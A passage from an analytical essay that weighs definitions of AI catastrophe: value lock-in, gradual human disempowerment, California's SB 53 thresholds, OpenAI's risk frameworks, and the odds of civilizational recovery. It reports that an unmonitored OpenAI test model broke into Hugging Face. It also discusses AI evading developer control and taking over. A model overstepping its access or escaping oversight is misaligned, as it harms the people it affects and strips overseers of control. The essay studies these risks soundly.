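*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organization Forethought, argues that a regime needn't have all this technology at the start. Suppose a world government can very probably hold power for 10 years. It might use those years to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could then come long before anyone was able to build a permanent institution.

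This works only if the regime becomes safer quickly enough. If it has a 10 percent chance of falling in each stage, its risk per year halves at every stage, but it still has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk per stage also halves, from 10 percent to 5 percent and so on, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

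MacAskill describes other ways values could persist. People might design their successors to share their views, or alter their own minds so that they could never give up a religion or a party. He expects a dictator with this technology might not need to watch the population, because people would support the regime by design. He also points out that those in power may be able to change the arrangement at any time but never want to.

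The usual definition of irreversibility is hard to apply to a ruler who could give up power but never will. The change is permanent, yet the ruler could reverse it and no one else could. The distinction between permanent and irreversible is even less clear if the ruler is an AI system built to reject certain changes. For this reason, Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by uncertainty rather than by what anyone is able to do. A feature of the future is locked in once there is much less uncertainty than before about how it will turn out. This definition is convenient for forecasting, but it also covers human extinction, as well as a thoughtful society that is open to argument but unlikely to change its mind.

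The arguments rest on different assumptions, and a reader could accept one and reject the others.

| Argument | What has to be true |
| --- | --- |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI can replace people in most of the work that institutions depend on. Competition keeps pushing institutions to switch. People fail to act before they lose their leverage. |
| Finnveden and colleagues | AGI is possible. Its makers can give it chosen goals and keep those goals stable. An institution with overwhelming power wants to preserve them. |
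| MacAskill | AGI probably arrives within decades and greatly speeds up other technology. People with power try to keep it, and early success makes later success easier. |

If nobody learns how to give AI systems the goals they want, no human founder can lock anything in, and Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI would probably rule instead. Even solving this problem may not keep people in charge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even if every system did what its user wanted, people would voluntarily hand AI more and more power in a vicious cycle.

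### Taking decisions back

People may be able to reverse the process once they notice the harm it does. If automated courts began to rule badly, for instance, a country could bring back human judges. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility of dealing with such problems as they emerge, and offers a rough guess that scenarios of this kind are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

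Jedlička thinks people would fight back, and criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that automated security forces would suppress any revolt. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička imagines a future struggle between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and people who have lost work or autonomy to it. Many of the people who have lost out would be skilled professionals, so they might be better at organizing than earlier machine-breakers.

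Resistance makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but may not make disempowerment itself much less likely. As Jedlička acknowledges, the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts. Strikes are least effective where machines have replaced people most completely, so people have to act while institutions still need them, when the harms of delegation may look small. A firm or country that limited delegation alone would also fall behind others.

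The objection therefore holds only if the harms become obvious while people still have enough influence to respond. Gradual change gives them more warning than a sudden takeover, provided that somebody is measuring how much influence they have left. Nobody knows how likely early warning is, and the answer probably differs between institutions. A school can rehire teachers fairly easily, but it would be much harder to reverse the change in an army that has dismissed its soldiers and relies on machines to guard the government.

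### Competition and conflict

Even if people in one country lost their influence for good, people in other countries might keep theirs. Jedlička expects AI to follow different paths in the United States, China and the European Union because their laws and institutions are very different. Jedlička therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". Countries where people kept control could put pressure on the rest, even without a war. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

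MacAskill replies that competition may end. If AI makes technology advance explosively, a country with a small lead could soon dominate all the others. Defence might instead become so much easier than attack that borders never change again. Two rival governments could also sign a treaty and build AI systems in both countries to enforce it forever.

Finnveden and colleagues add that instability may only postpone the outcome. Suppose the world has a 0.1 percent chance each year of entering an arrangement that nobody can leave. The chance that it has done so is 63 percent after 1,000 years and 99 percent after 5,000. This calculation relies on the strong assumptions that the yearly chance does not fall over time and that the arrangement is impossible to leave rather than just very durable.

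Competition is a more serious problem for the lock-in arguments than for Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment. A locked-in constitution has to survive every challenge, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require a stable regime. Firms and governments run by AI could rise and fall for thousands of years with people shut out of all of them. Competition is also one of the causes of disempowerment, since a country that insists on human commanders may lose to one that doesn't. Competition could therefore bring down a dictatorship without giving power back to people.

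### Giving up influence by choice

People might also choose to give up influence, and be right to do so. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might handle hard problems much better. Such transfers could even increase people's effective control. In Chin and colleagues' terms, people would achieve more of their important goals while setting fewer of the smaller ones.

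Some kinds of permanence may be good, and Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights and a ban on weapons that could destroy civilization as examples. They suggest the best institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. Such a society would be very stable, but its people would still have influence over it.

Delegating government to an AI is therefore much easier to defend if people can cancel the arrangement. They lose little by keeping the right to dismiss an AI that governs well, and they need that right in case it governs badly. However, a ban on a terrible weapon may work only if no later government can lift it, and competitors may not trust a promise that either side can withdraw. These are reasons to bind people on particular questions, but not to end their ability to govern themselves.

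Consent doesn't settle the matter either. Even if 90 percent of adults voted for a permanent AI government, people born later would have had no say. And if the government could shape what those people wanted, their approval would be weak evidence that they were well governed.

A supporter of handing over control could still say that what matters is how good the future is, not who decides it. MacAskill argues that anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad for the long-term future must believe that a civilization run by AI would be worse than one run by people, which is a judgement about values. He suspects most readers will share this belief. But if AI would reliably govern better and remain open to correction by good arguments, losing human control might be worth accepting. People would have to be confident of this before giving up the means of correcting a mistake.

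### Case C and the other three

The people in case C live well but can never again change who or what governs them. Whether this permanently disempowers humanity depends on who or what rules. If a small group of humans holds power forever, nearly everyone has lost their influence, but humanity as a whole has not. The rulers could in principle restore self-government, so the change is irreversible for their subjects, while for the rulers it is permanent only because they never choose to reverse it. If an AI system enforces a fixed constitution that no human can amend, or if power has gradually passed to a mass of automated firms and agencies that nobody directs, the change is irreversible for everyone.

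The people have health, safety and wealth, so they are not incapacitated in any ordinary sense, and the case doesn't depend on their being dominated. But on Chin and colleagues' definition, they control less than their comfort suggests. They can't reset the goal that matters most, and if the rulers would keep them prosperous whatever the people did, their prosperity doesn't show that they control anything.

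The argument of Kulveit and colleagues also gives a reason to doubt that the comfort would last, since the rulers would be providing for people they didn't need. Case C stipulates that it lasts. But if there were even a 1 percent chance per century that the rulers permanently stopped providing, the chance that people would still be living well after 10,000 years would be about 37 percent. A free society can also go wrong, but its members have some chance of putting things right.

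Most realistic versions of Case C should therefore count as catastrophic, even though nobody dies and nothing collapses. The clearest exception would be a future in which good government was guaranteed and the rulers kept learning from the people they governed. Pursuing that future would still be an enormous gamble, because no one could verify the guarantee in advance.

The attack in case A does not permanently take away anyone's influence, but the response to it might. MacAskill notes that widespread surveillance would help prevent attacks with biological weapons and would also help those in power keep it. An emergency surveillance system that outlasted the five years of rebuilding could be the first stage of a lock-in.

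In case B, the collapse would probably destroy the data centres and factories that a permanent regime would need. The survivors would be poor and few, but they could still choose how to govern themselves. Someone who cares most about human influence might therefore think case C is worse, despite the deaths in case B.

Case D, which stipulates that people could repair their institutions at any time, is closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Their argument is a reason to doubt that people would keep this ability. Fifty years of handing work to AI would weaken the institutions and end their dependence on people, which once gave people power over them. People who wanted to repair the institutions might then have no way to do it, even if the repair were technically simple.

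## The case for counting deaths and damage instead

Counting the dead after an explosion is much easier than measuring how much influence people have over their government. Someone who wants a criterion that courts and companies can use might therefore define a catastrophe by harm that people can observe soon after it happens. An event would qualify if it killed or injured enough people or destroyed enough property, whether or not society later recovered.

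California has put a definition of this kind into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers frontier models, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. As the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

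- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both a large enough loss and one of these kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists them as alternatives, which would make the act much broader. On that reading, a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon capable of injuring at most ten people would pose a catastrophic risk, though it would not under the statute. The definition applies whether or not the harm can be undone.

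### Why a countable test might be better

One argument is that courts and regulators need a test they can apply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a large developer can face a civil penalty under SB 53 of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own safety framework, makes prohibited deceptive statements or fails to publish and report what the act requires. Developers therefore need to know in advance which risks their frameworks must cover. Hospital records and insurance claims can usually show within months or a few years whether an incident passed a threshold for deaths or damage. Irreversibility can take much longer to judge. For example, a court in the first century after the fall of the Western Chou could not have ruled on whether China would reunify.

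The count still depends on judgment, though, because the act defines a catastrophic *risk*. Somebody has to predict the harm and decide whether it is "foreseeable" and whether the model would "materially contribute" to it. If a terrorist uses a textbook, a chemistry degree and a chatbot, it may be hard to say how much the chatbot contributed.

The main advantage of counting deaths and damage is that people can check predictions about moderately large disasters. Suppose an expert estimates a 5 percent chance each year of an AI incident that kills more than 50 people. If the estimate is right, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one within twenty years, so twenty years without one would be some evidence that the estimate was too high. The same twenty years would provide very little evidence about an estimate that civilization has a 1 percent chance of collapsing irreversibly this century.

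It also seems obvious that a recoverable disaster can be bad enough to prevent. Governments regulate aircraft, dams and medicines without asking whether humanity would recover from an accident. The attack in case A kills 10 million people, which is 200,000 times California's threshold. If the law covered only irreversible losses, a developer might have no legal duty to prevent those deaths. This is a strong argument for covering recoverable disasters in law, but it doesn't show that case A is as bad as extinction. Someone who gives irreversible losses far more weight can accept the argument.

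The last argument is that proof of irreversibility would come too late to prevent the change, because the best proof that nobody can undo a change is that people have tried everything and failed. Until then, a company could always reply that someone might yet find a way to undo it. This is a decisive objection to requiring proof, but a law could instead act on a material risk of irreversible loss, just as SB 53 acts on a risk of 50 deaths. Under the argument from option value, the possibility of irreversible loss is also a reason for caution long before anyone has proof.

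Counting deaths also comes too late if people wait for deaths before acting. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late changes to SB 53 narrowed some categories of "critical safety incident" to those that result in harm. The narrower categories are easier to apply but may exclude near misses, which often provide warning with the least harm.

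In 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, by its chief scientist's account, it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company did not wait for anything close to 50 deaths before making changes. It paused some training for two weeks and added monitoring that uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors (OpenAI, 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*).

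It is better to define the harm people are trying to prevent by deaths and damage, and to use an earlier indicator to decide when to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its internal policy on the most serious risks, defines severe harm by casualties and cost but ties safeguards to what a model can do. A model at the "High" level could significantly increase existing risks, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it.

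### The definitions compared

OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026). The policy is both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It uses "systemic risk" to mean the risks that either set of rules covers.

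| Text | Harm that counts | Other conditions | Role of irreversibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, as enacted in 2025: "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | A foreseeable and material risk; a single incident; one of three kinds of model conduct | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025: "severe harm" and the test for tracking a risk | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Plausible, measurable and net new | One of two ways to meet the last condition, "instantaneous or irremediable" |
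| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026: "systemic risk" | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident | A foreseeable and material risk | None in the definition |

If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is about 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times California's for damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 100 people could be a catastrophe under SB 53 but fall well short of severe harm under OpenAI's internal policy. OpenAI acknowledges that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. It says it set the higher threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

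The threshold of 50 people does not follow from any theory of catastrophe, and an earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Any such threshold will also give some odd results. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither half of California's test, although most people would think it worse than one that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody. The final act also excludes losses in equity value, so a fall in share prices would not count, however large.

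The single-incident requirement matters more. If AI systems carried out twenty separate cyberattacks that each cost $100 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would reach the threshold. Vredenburgh finds the same difficulty in the precautionary principle, since harms that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together. The requirement also means that SB 53 covers Kasirzadeh's accumulative path poorly. The act might apply to the final shock that brings down a weakened society, but not to most of the smaller harms that weakened it.

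Legal tests also differ in how closely they tie the harm to the developer. New York's 2025 RAISE Act bill, which also covers frontier AI, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, which calls this a narrower standard than California's. A 5 percent chance that a model would help someone kill 1,000 people might well be foreseeable and material, but those deaths would be hard to call probable. For rare and enormous disasters, this wording could matter more than the number of deaths a law requires.

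Finally, a threshold doesn't rank the disasters above it. Under California's definition, an incident that killed 51 people and one that killed everyone would both be catastrophes. A developer that cared only about complying with the act might concentrate on the smaller and more frequent kind. The two levels in the Preparedness Framework partly fix this. One of its Critical thresholds concerns models that could help an expert develop a new biological threat, which OpenAI thinks could cause millions of deaths. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But this threshold still doesn't distinguish millions of deaths from extinction.

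### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

OpenAI applies its strictest procedures to "tracked" capabilities, of which there are currently three kinds: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a way in which the capability could cause severe harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests can track how close a model is to being able to cause the harm.
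- **Severe.** The harm could reach the level in the table.
- **Net new.** Nobody could already cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harms at once, or nobody can stop them because no workable remedy exists.

The fifth criterion requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, so a fast harm can meet it even if society soon recovers, and a slow harm can meet it if nobody could feasibly repair the damage. Only harms that are both slow and repairable fail. Suppose criminals used AI to defraud health insurers of $30 billion a year for ten years, and better checks could have stopped them in any of those years. The $300 billion total would be severe, but the harm would fail the criterion because it was gradual and could have been remedied.

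The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives the criterion as "immediate or irreversible", but a summary by The Decoder misreports it as "irreversible". OpenAI can track the risk of an attack like the one in case A under the actual wording, but wouldn't under the shortened version, because hospitals and power are running again within five years.

"Irremediable" is also weaker than "irreversible" in the sense that matters for humanity's future. An outcome is irremediable if nobody can prevent the harm once the outcome has happened, which is closer to a point of no return than to an unrecoverable collapse. If someone releases a contagious virus that nobody can contain, for example, thousands of deaths may be inevitable even though society will be back to normal in three years.

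The four test cases show how the third and fifth criteria work together.

| Case | Severe? | Instantaneous or irremediable? | Could it meet both? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: an attack kills 10 million people | Yes | Instantaneous | Yes |
| B: a collapse takes 500 years to reverse | Yes | The deaths are felt at once, and no quick remedy exists | Yes |
| C: comfortable people can never change who governs them | No | Irremediable | No |
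| D: institutions weaken over fifty years | Only if the economic damage is large enough | Neither, as long as repair is feasible | No |

Case C easily meets the fifth criterion but fails on severity, because people lose neither their lives nor their wealth. The policy therefore covers a slow, irreversible disaster only if it also kills or impoverishes enough people.

Case D fails the fifth criterion, and there is a sensible reason for leaving such harms out. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the criteria as a way to choose which capabilities to prepare for in advance. If a harm appears slowly and people can repair it, they have time to notice and respond. But people may not repair a harm even if they can. In case D the repair gets harder every decade, so a policy that waited until the damage was irremediable would start tracking the risk too late to do much about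 it.

The word "irremediable" has had some practical effect. OpenAI made self-improvement a separate tracked category partly because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities is "potentially irremediable". At the Critical level, a model could fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI worries that new risks would then appear faster than people could identify them, including risks to human control of the AI system. The policy comes closest to the concerns behind case C in this category, although its definition of severe harm still covers only casualties and economic damage.

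The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, but the company removed it in 2025 on the ground that its risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI didn't specify which criterion they failed. It added that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, and that it would handle them through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thinks this doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. He points out that the old Critical threshold described content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act. His objection has some force, because a government with such a tool might never lose an election. If persuasion can entrench a regime, its worst effects would be irremediable, and the framework would miss them because they can't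 easily be counted in deaths or dollars.

OpenAI may soon change these criteria. On 18 August 2026 it said it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. *Path to Astra* shows that OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it designated its model Astra the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety cases and stricter evidence of aligned behaviour during training. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the April 2025 wording is probably still in force. The announced changes are more about how to contain and monitor models than about which harms count.

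### What the count leaves out

The main objection to counting deaths and damage is that it misses case C. The people there are healthy and prosperous, so casualty figures and insurance claims would not reveal the problem. Even an AI system that escaped its developer's control and quietly took over a government would fall outside California's definition if the takeover posed no material risk of enough deaths, injuries or property losses.

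OpenAI's leaders seem to regard the loss of human control over the future as among the worst possible outcomes. In late November 2026, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that it would be better to leave superintelligence unbuilt than to give up "humanity's control over its own future". But the company's definition of severe harm includes that loss only if it also causes enough deaths or financial loss.

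A defender of counting could reply that other laws protect self-government, and that a law about dangerous AI models needn't do everything. This is a fair point about any one statute, but it is less reassuring as a general answer because those other laws have already failed in case C. A defender could also say that most attempts to seize power would involve violence, which would show up in the count. That may be true of coups, but not of the gradual path that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

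The best reply is that a criterion can be observable without being limited to deaths and money. The Frontier Governance Framework already lists harmful manipulation and loss of control as systemic risks, and it defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Engineers can test part of this by ordering a shutdown and seeing whether it works. Governments could run similar tests on themselves. For example, a city could switch off its housing allocation software for a week to see whether staff can still do the job, or check whether it could replace the supplier within a year. Repeated failures would be evidence that people were losing control, and that evidence could come while they were still able to regain it.

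Measures of irreversibility are so far much less developed than counts of deaths and damage. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, and its levels for loss of control mostly describe how autonomous and deceptive a model can be. Altman and Brockman propose common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Their first threshold would give priority to how well people can monitor a model. These measures might help people decide when to slow down, but none of them shows how much a society depends on AI. For example, a parliament could keep every legal power over an automated state, and every shutdown test in a single agency could succeed, even though the state could not do without the system as a whole.

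Lawmakers would also have to decide how much loss of control counts as a catastrophe. The threshold would be partly arbitrary, but so was California's choice between 50 deaths and 100. It is harder to find a measure of influence that falls early enough to be useful and that the people in power can't easily manipulate.

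## Whether civilization could recover from a collapse caused by AI

A global collapse would count as severe harm under OpenAI's policy whether or not people later rebuilt. Someone who reserves "catastrophic" for irreversible losses would apply the word only if civilization never recovered. The less likely survivors are to rebuild, the more reliably a collapse indicates an irreversible loss. Writers on the subject disagree about how likely recovery is.

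### Past collapses and their neighbours

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population took about two centuries to recover. According to Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video script summarizing a chapter of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the plague did little to hold back Europe's technology or economy. Hiroshima recovered faster from the atomic bomb, which killed about 140,000 people and destroyed or damaged nine tenths of the buildings. A bank reopened and some trains were running within days, and the city regained its old population within a decade.

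Neither case is much like a global collapse. The plague left Europe's fields, tools and buildings intact, and *Disasters and History* distinguishes such shocks from those that destroy capital and infrastructure. A pandemic designed with AI would resemble the plague in this respect, but a cyberattack that wrecked power grids would not. Hiroshima lost its buildings, but the rest of Japan could help. Both losses were also small by comparison. The Black Death killed about a tenth of the world's population, and A Happier World knows of no collapse that killed more than a fifth.

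Davies (2024), in *From Regions to the World*, describes how the great Maya cities failed in the eighth and ninth centuries. A simpler society grew up to the north in Yucatán, but the older civilization never revived. In other cases newcomers took over, as Arab conquerors did when the Sassanian Empire collapsed. Its collapse came within about a century of a volcanic eruption in 536 and a plague that killed 30 to 40 percent of people in the eastern Mediterranean and Middle East.

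Davies points out that all these collapses were regional. Following Tainter, he argues that a collapsing society with equally complex neighbours rarely collapses completely, because the neighbours invade and keep it going at a lower level. He thinks trade and communication have now joined the old civilizations into one, which makes a general collapse less likely but more severe, and recovery from it "unlikely".

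This is a good reason not to treat Hiroshima as a model for the whole world, and a stronger one than Kasirzadeh's point that disruption now spreads quickly. But it doesn't show that people need neighbours to recover. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), the collapse researcher Luke Kemp lists five regions that produced the world's first states, two of them in the Americas. The American states arose without help from those in Asia and Africa. Kemp puts the usual gap between intensive farming and the first states at about 3,000 years. So people have more than once built complex societies from very little, though slowly. It is harder to judge whether they could rebuild industry, because it has arisen only once.

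### When collapse made life better

Kemp also questions whether collapse was a disaster for most of the people who lived through it. He calls large early states "Goliaths", which he defines as collections of hierarchies that some people impose on others by violence. In his account, they form where food is easy to see, steal and store, where a small group can monopolize the best weapons, and where people can't easily leave. Farming in Papua New Guinea is about as old as in Egypt, but the bananas, yams and taro grown there spoil faster than grain, and no state emerged.

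Over time, elites take more from the people and the land. This makes the society fragile, and eventually a war, a disease or a change in climate breaks it. Survivors could then escape taxes and domination by going back to farming. In Damian Carrington's interview *‘Self-termination is most likely’* (2025), Kemp says that people "actually got taller and healthier" after the fall of Rome.

If this is right, a collapse in Tainter's political sense can benefit most people, which is another reason not to use collapse alone as the criterion for catastrophe. But the evidence is limited. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), a review of Kemp's book, notes that the book covers more than 300 states but that 99.99 percent of the people of those millennia are missing from the historical record. The taller skeletons are also those of survivors, who may have done well partly because fewer people shared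 the land. Some historians make a similar claim about the Black Death, but the economic historian Gregory Clark found that its survivors' gains disappeared within a century.

The publisher's summary of *Goliath's Curse* by Kemp (2025) describes a future collapse as likely to be "global, swift and irreversible", and Kemp doesn't expect it to be a liberation. Such a collapse would be deadly because most people in a modern city could not grow food without industry, whereas a Roman peasant could grow it without the empire. But a deadly collapse would not necessarily be irreversible, since that depends on whether the survivors' descendants could rebuild civilization.

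### Would anyone survive?

In research from 2020, Luisa Rodriguez considered three disasters and asked whether each would lead to human extinction within about a generation:

- Half the world's people die, but infrastructure and climate are unharmed. She thinks extinction is exceedingly unlikely.
- Ninety percent die, and there is severe damage to infrastructure and a long winter caused by soot or dust. She thinks extinction is very unlikely.
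- All but 800,000 people die, with similar or worse damage. She thinks extinction is fairly unlikely, but is less sure.

In her view, extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left.

Survivors would have what Rodriguez calls a grace period, when they could live on leftover supplies for between a year and a decade while they learned to feed themselves. Learning this would be hard. The members of the Franklin expedition were fit and well equipped, but they died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit. However, between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez expects more than 50 million of them could carry on without any global system.

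Her other main argument is that scattered groups face mostly separate dangers. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same 99 percent chance, the chance that all die out rises to 45 percent, though she finds a 99 percent chance implausible for groups that large. The result depends heavily on independence, and she acknowledges that it understates the risk if one cause could destroy many groups.

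### How long regrowth would take

Suppose a collapse cuts the population from 8 billion to 80 million, and it then grows by 1 percent a year. It returns to 8 billion after t years, where

80 million × 1.01ᵗ = 8 billion, so t = ln 100 / ln 1.01 ≈ 463

Humanity could therefore lose 99 percent of its members and regain its numbers in less than five centuries, so a large loss isn't necessarily permanent. In case B, where 90 percent die, regrowth at this rate would take about 231 years, so the 500 years in that case allow for slower growth.

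The calculation leaves out a lot. Even if the Black Death killed half of Europe's people, the population grew back over two centuries at an average of only 0.35 percent a year. At that rate, recovery would take about 1,330 years instead of 463. A commenter on Rodriguez's later work worries that birth rates, already low in many countries, might not rise again; without growth, the population would never recover.

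The calculation also assumes that no further disasters occur. In a comment on *Things usually end slowly*, the collapse researcher Haydn Belfield observes that past collapses typically involved several shocks close together. If a disaster halved the population once a century, regrowth from 80 million to 8 billion would take about 1,300 years. If one did so every 70 years, the disasters would cancel almost all the growth.

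Finally, population growth alone would not restore civilization. Farmers probably couldn't feed 8 billion people without industrial fertilizer, so industry would have to recover for the population to return to that size.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

Rodriguez made the most detailed estimate of whether civilization could recover, in a draft written between October 2019 and April 2020. She assumed the worst plausible setback, in which survivors lose both industry and farming. She expects farming to return quickly, because people invented it in several places once the climate became stable after the last ice age. Industry might not return so easily. Some historians think that Rome and Song dynasty China came close to an industrial revolution, while others think Britain's depended on a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. An industrial revolution began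 independently only once, but that doesn't settle the disagreement, because the world was so connected by then that other regions copied Britain before they could industrialize by themselves.

She therefore considered an average wait of 10,000 years between farming and industry, and a pessimistic wait of 90,000 years. She estimated that things left over from the old world would make the process 3 to 90 times faster, shortening the wait to between 100 and 3,700 years, or between 1,000 and 33,000 years in the pessimistic case.

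The chance of recovery then depends on whether industry returns before some natural disaster wipes people out. If each has a constant chance of happening in any year, the chance that recovery comes first is

T / (T + m)

where T is the average time to natural extinction and m is the average time to recovery. This simple formula comes within three percentage points of the results Rodriguez gives.

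| Time to rebuild industry | Chance of recovery if natural extinction has odds of 1 in 870,000 a year | Chance of recovery if the odds are 1 in 14,000 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 93% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 81% |
| 33,000 years | 97% | 32% |
| 300,000 years, as slow as the first time | 74% | 4.5% |

Her headline range of 97 to 99.99 percent uses the lower extinction rate, which is based on the long survival of the whole genus *Homo*. The higher rate is based only on the 200,000 years our own species has existed. Both rates come from a 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who present them as upper limits. They think the rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. With a rate of 1 in 87,000 and a wait of 33,000 years, the formula gives about 73 percent. The headline range therefore depends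 on the assumption that a few scattered survivors would be as hardy as the genus has been.

Rodriguez published the draft about two years later with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming might make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. Kemp's *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023) gives some grounds for concern, reporting that 6 of 16 known tipping elements in the climate, including the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, are highly likely to tip at 1.5 to 2°C of warming.

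According to A Happier World, MacAskill also thinks recovery is likely even if only 80 million people are left, although it could take centuries. Davies's pessimism may partly reflect a shorter time horizon. Recovery after 20,000 years would count as a success in Rodriguez's table, but a historian could reasonably call a gap that long the end of our civilization.

### Fuel, knowledge and values

Early industry ran on coal, and people have already mined much of the coal that was easiest to reach. A Happier World warns that 80 million survivors would find it very hard to industrialize without it. Rodriguez is less worried, because a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850, and charcoal could replace some coal. But she thinks the supply would support only one recovery or a few. This makes repeated collapses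 worse than a single collapse of the same size, because each recovery uses up fuel that the next would need.

People can also lose knowledge while things made with it are still in plain sight. Builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures and didn't regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. The inhabitants of Vanuatu's Torres Islands forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded for generations. Small populations are especially vulnerable because most pupils turn out a little worse than their teachers, and a small population has few exceptional pupils to make up for it.

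Rodriguez thinks books are the main difference today. There are about 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of them in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare. After the first atomic test, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked his chief librarian to plan for burying microfilm of the most important printed works. The librarian sketched a plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because the libraries of small university towns would probably survive anyway. Books can teach hygiene and crop rotation well, but they are worse at teaching surgery or precision metalwork, which people learn mostly by practice.

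Rodriguez's optimism depends more on surviving institutions and values than on surviving knowledge. She thinks knowledge would speed up recovery by a factor of 1.1 to 2, and institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, by a factor of 5 to 10, though she calls the second estimate very speculative. Without the second factor, the others multiply to between 0.5 and 9, so recovery could be slower than civilization's first development. In the pessimistic case, it could then take up to about 165,000 years. The chance of recovery would still be 84 percent at the lower extinction rate, but only about 8 percent at the higher one.

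In a comment beneath A Happier World's script, Belfield summarizes his chapter on recovery. He says a collapse is unlikely to cause extinction or be unrecoverable, though nobody can rule out either. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's, and he doubts that the right values would return. Kemp's theory makes this more plausible, because grain would still be easy to steal and the first group to recover good weapons would have a large advantage over its neighbours.

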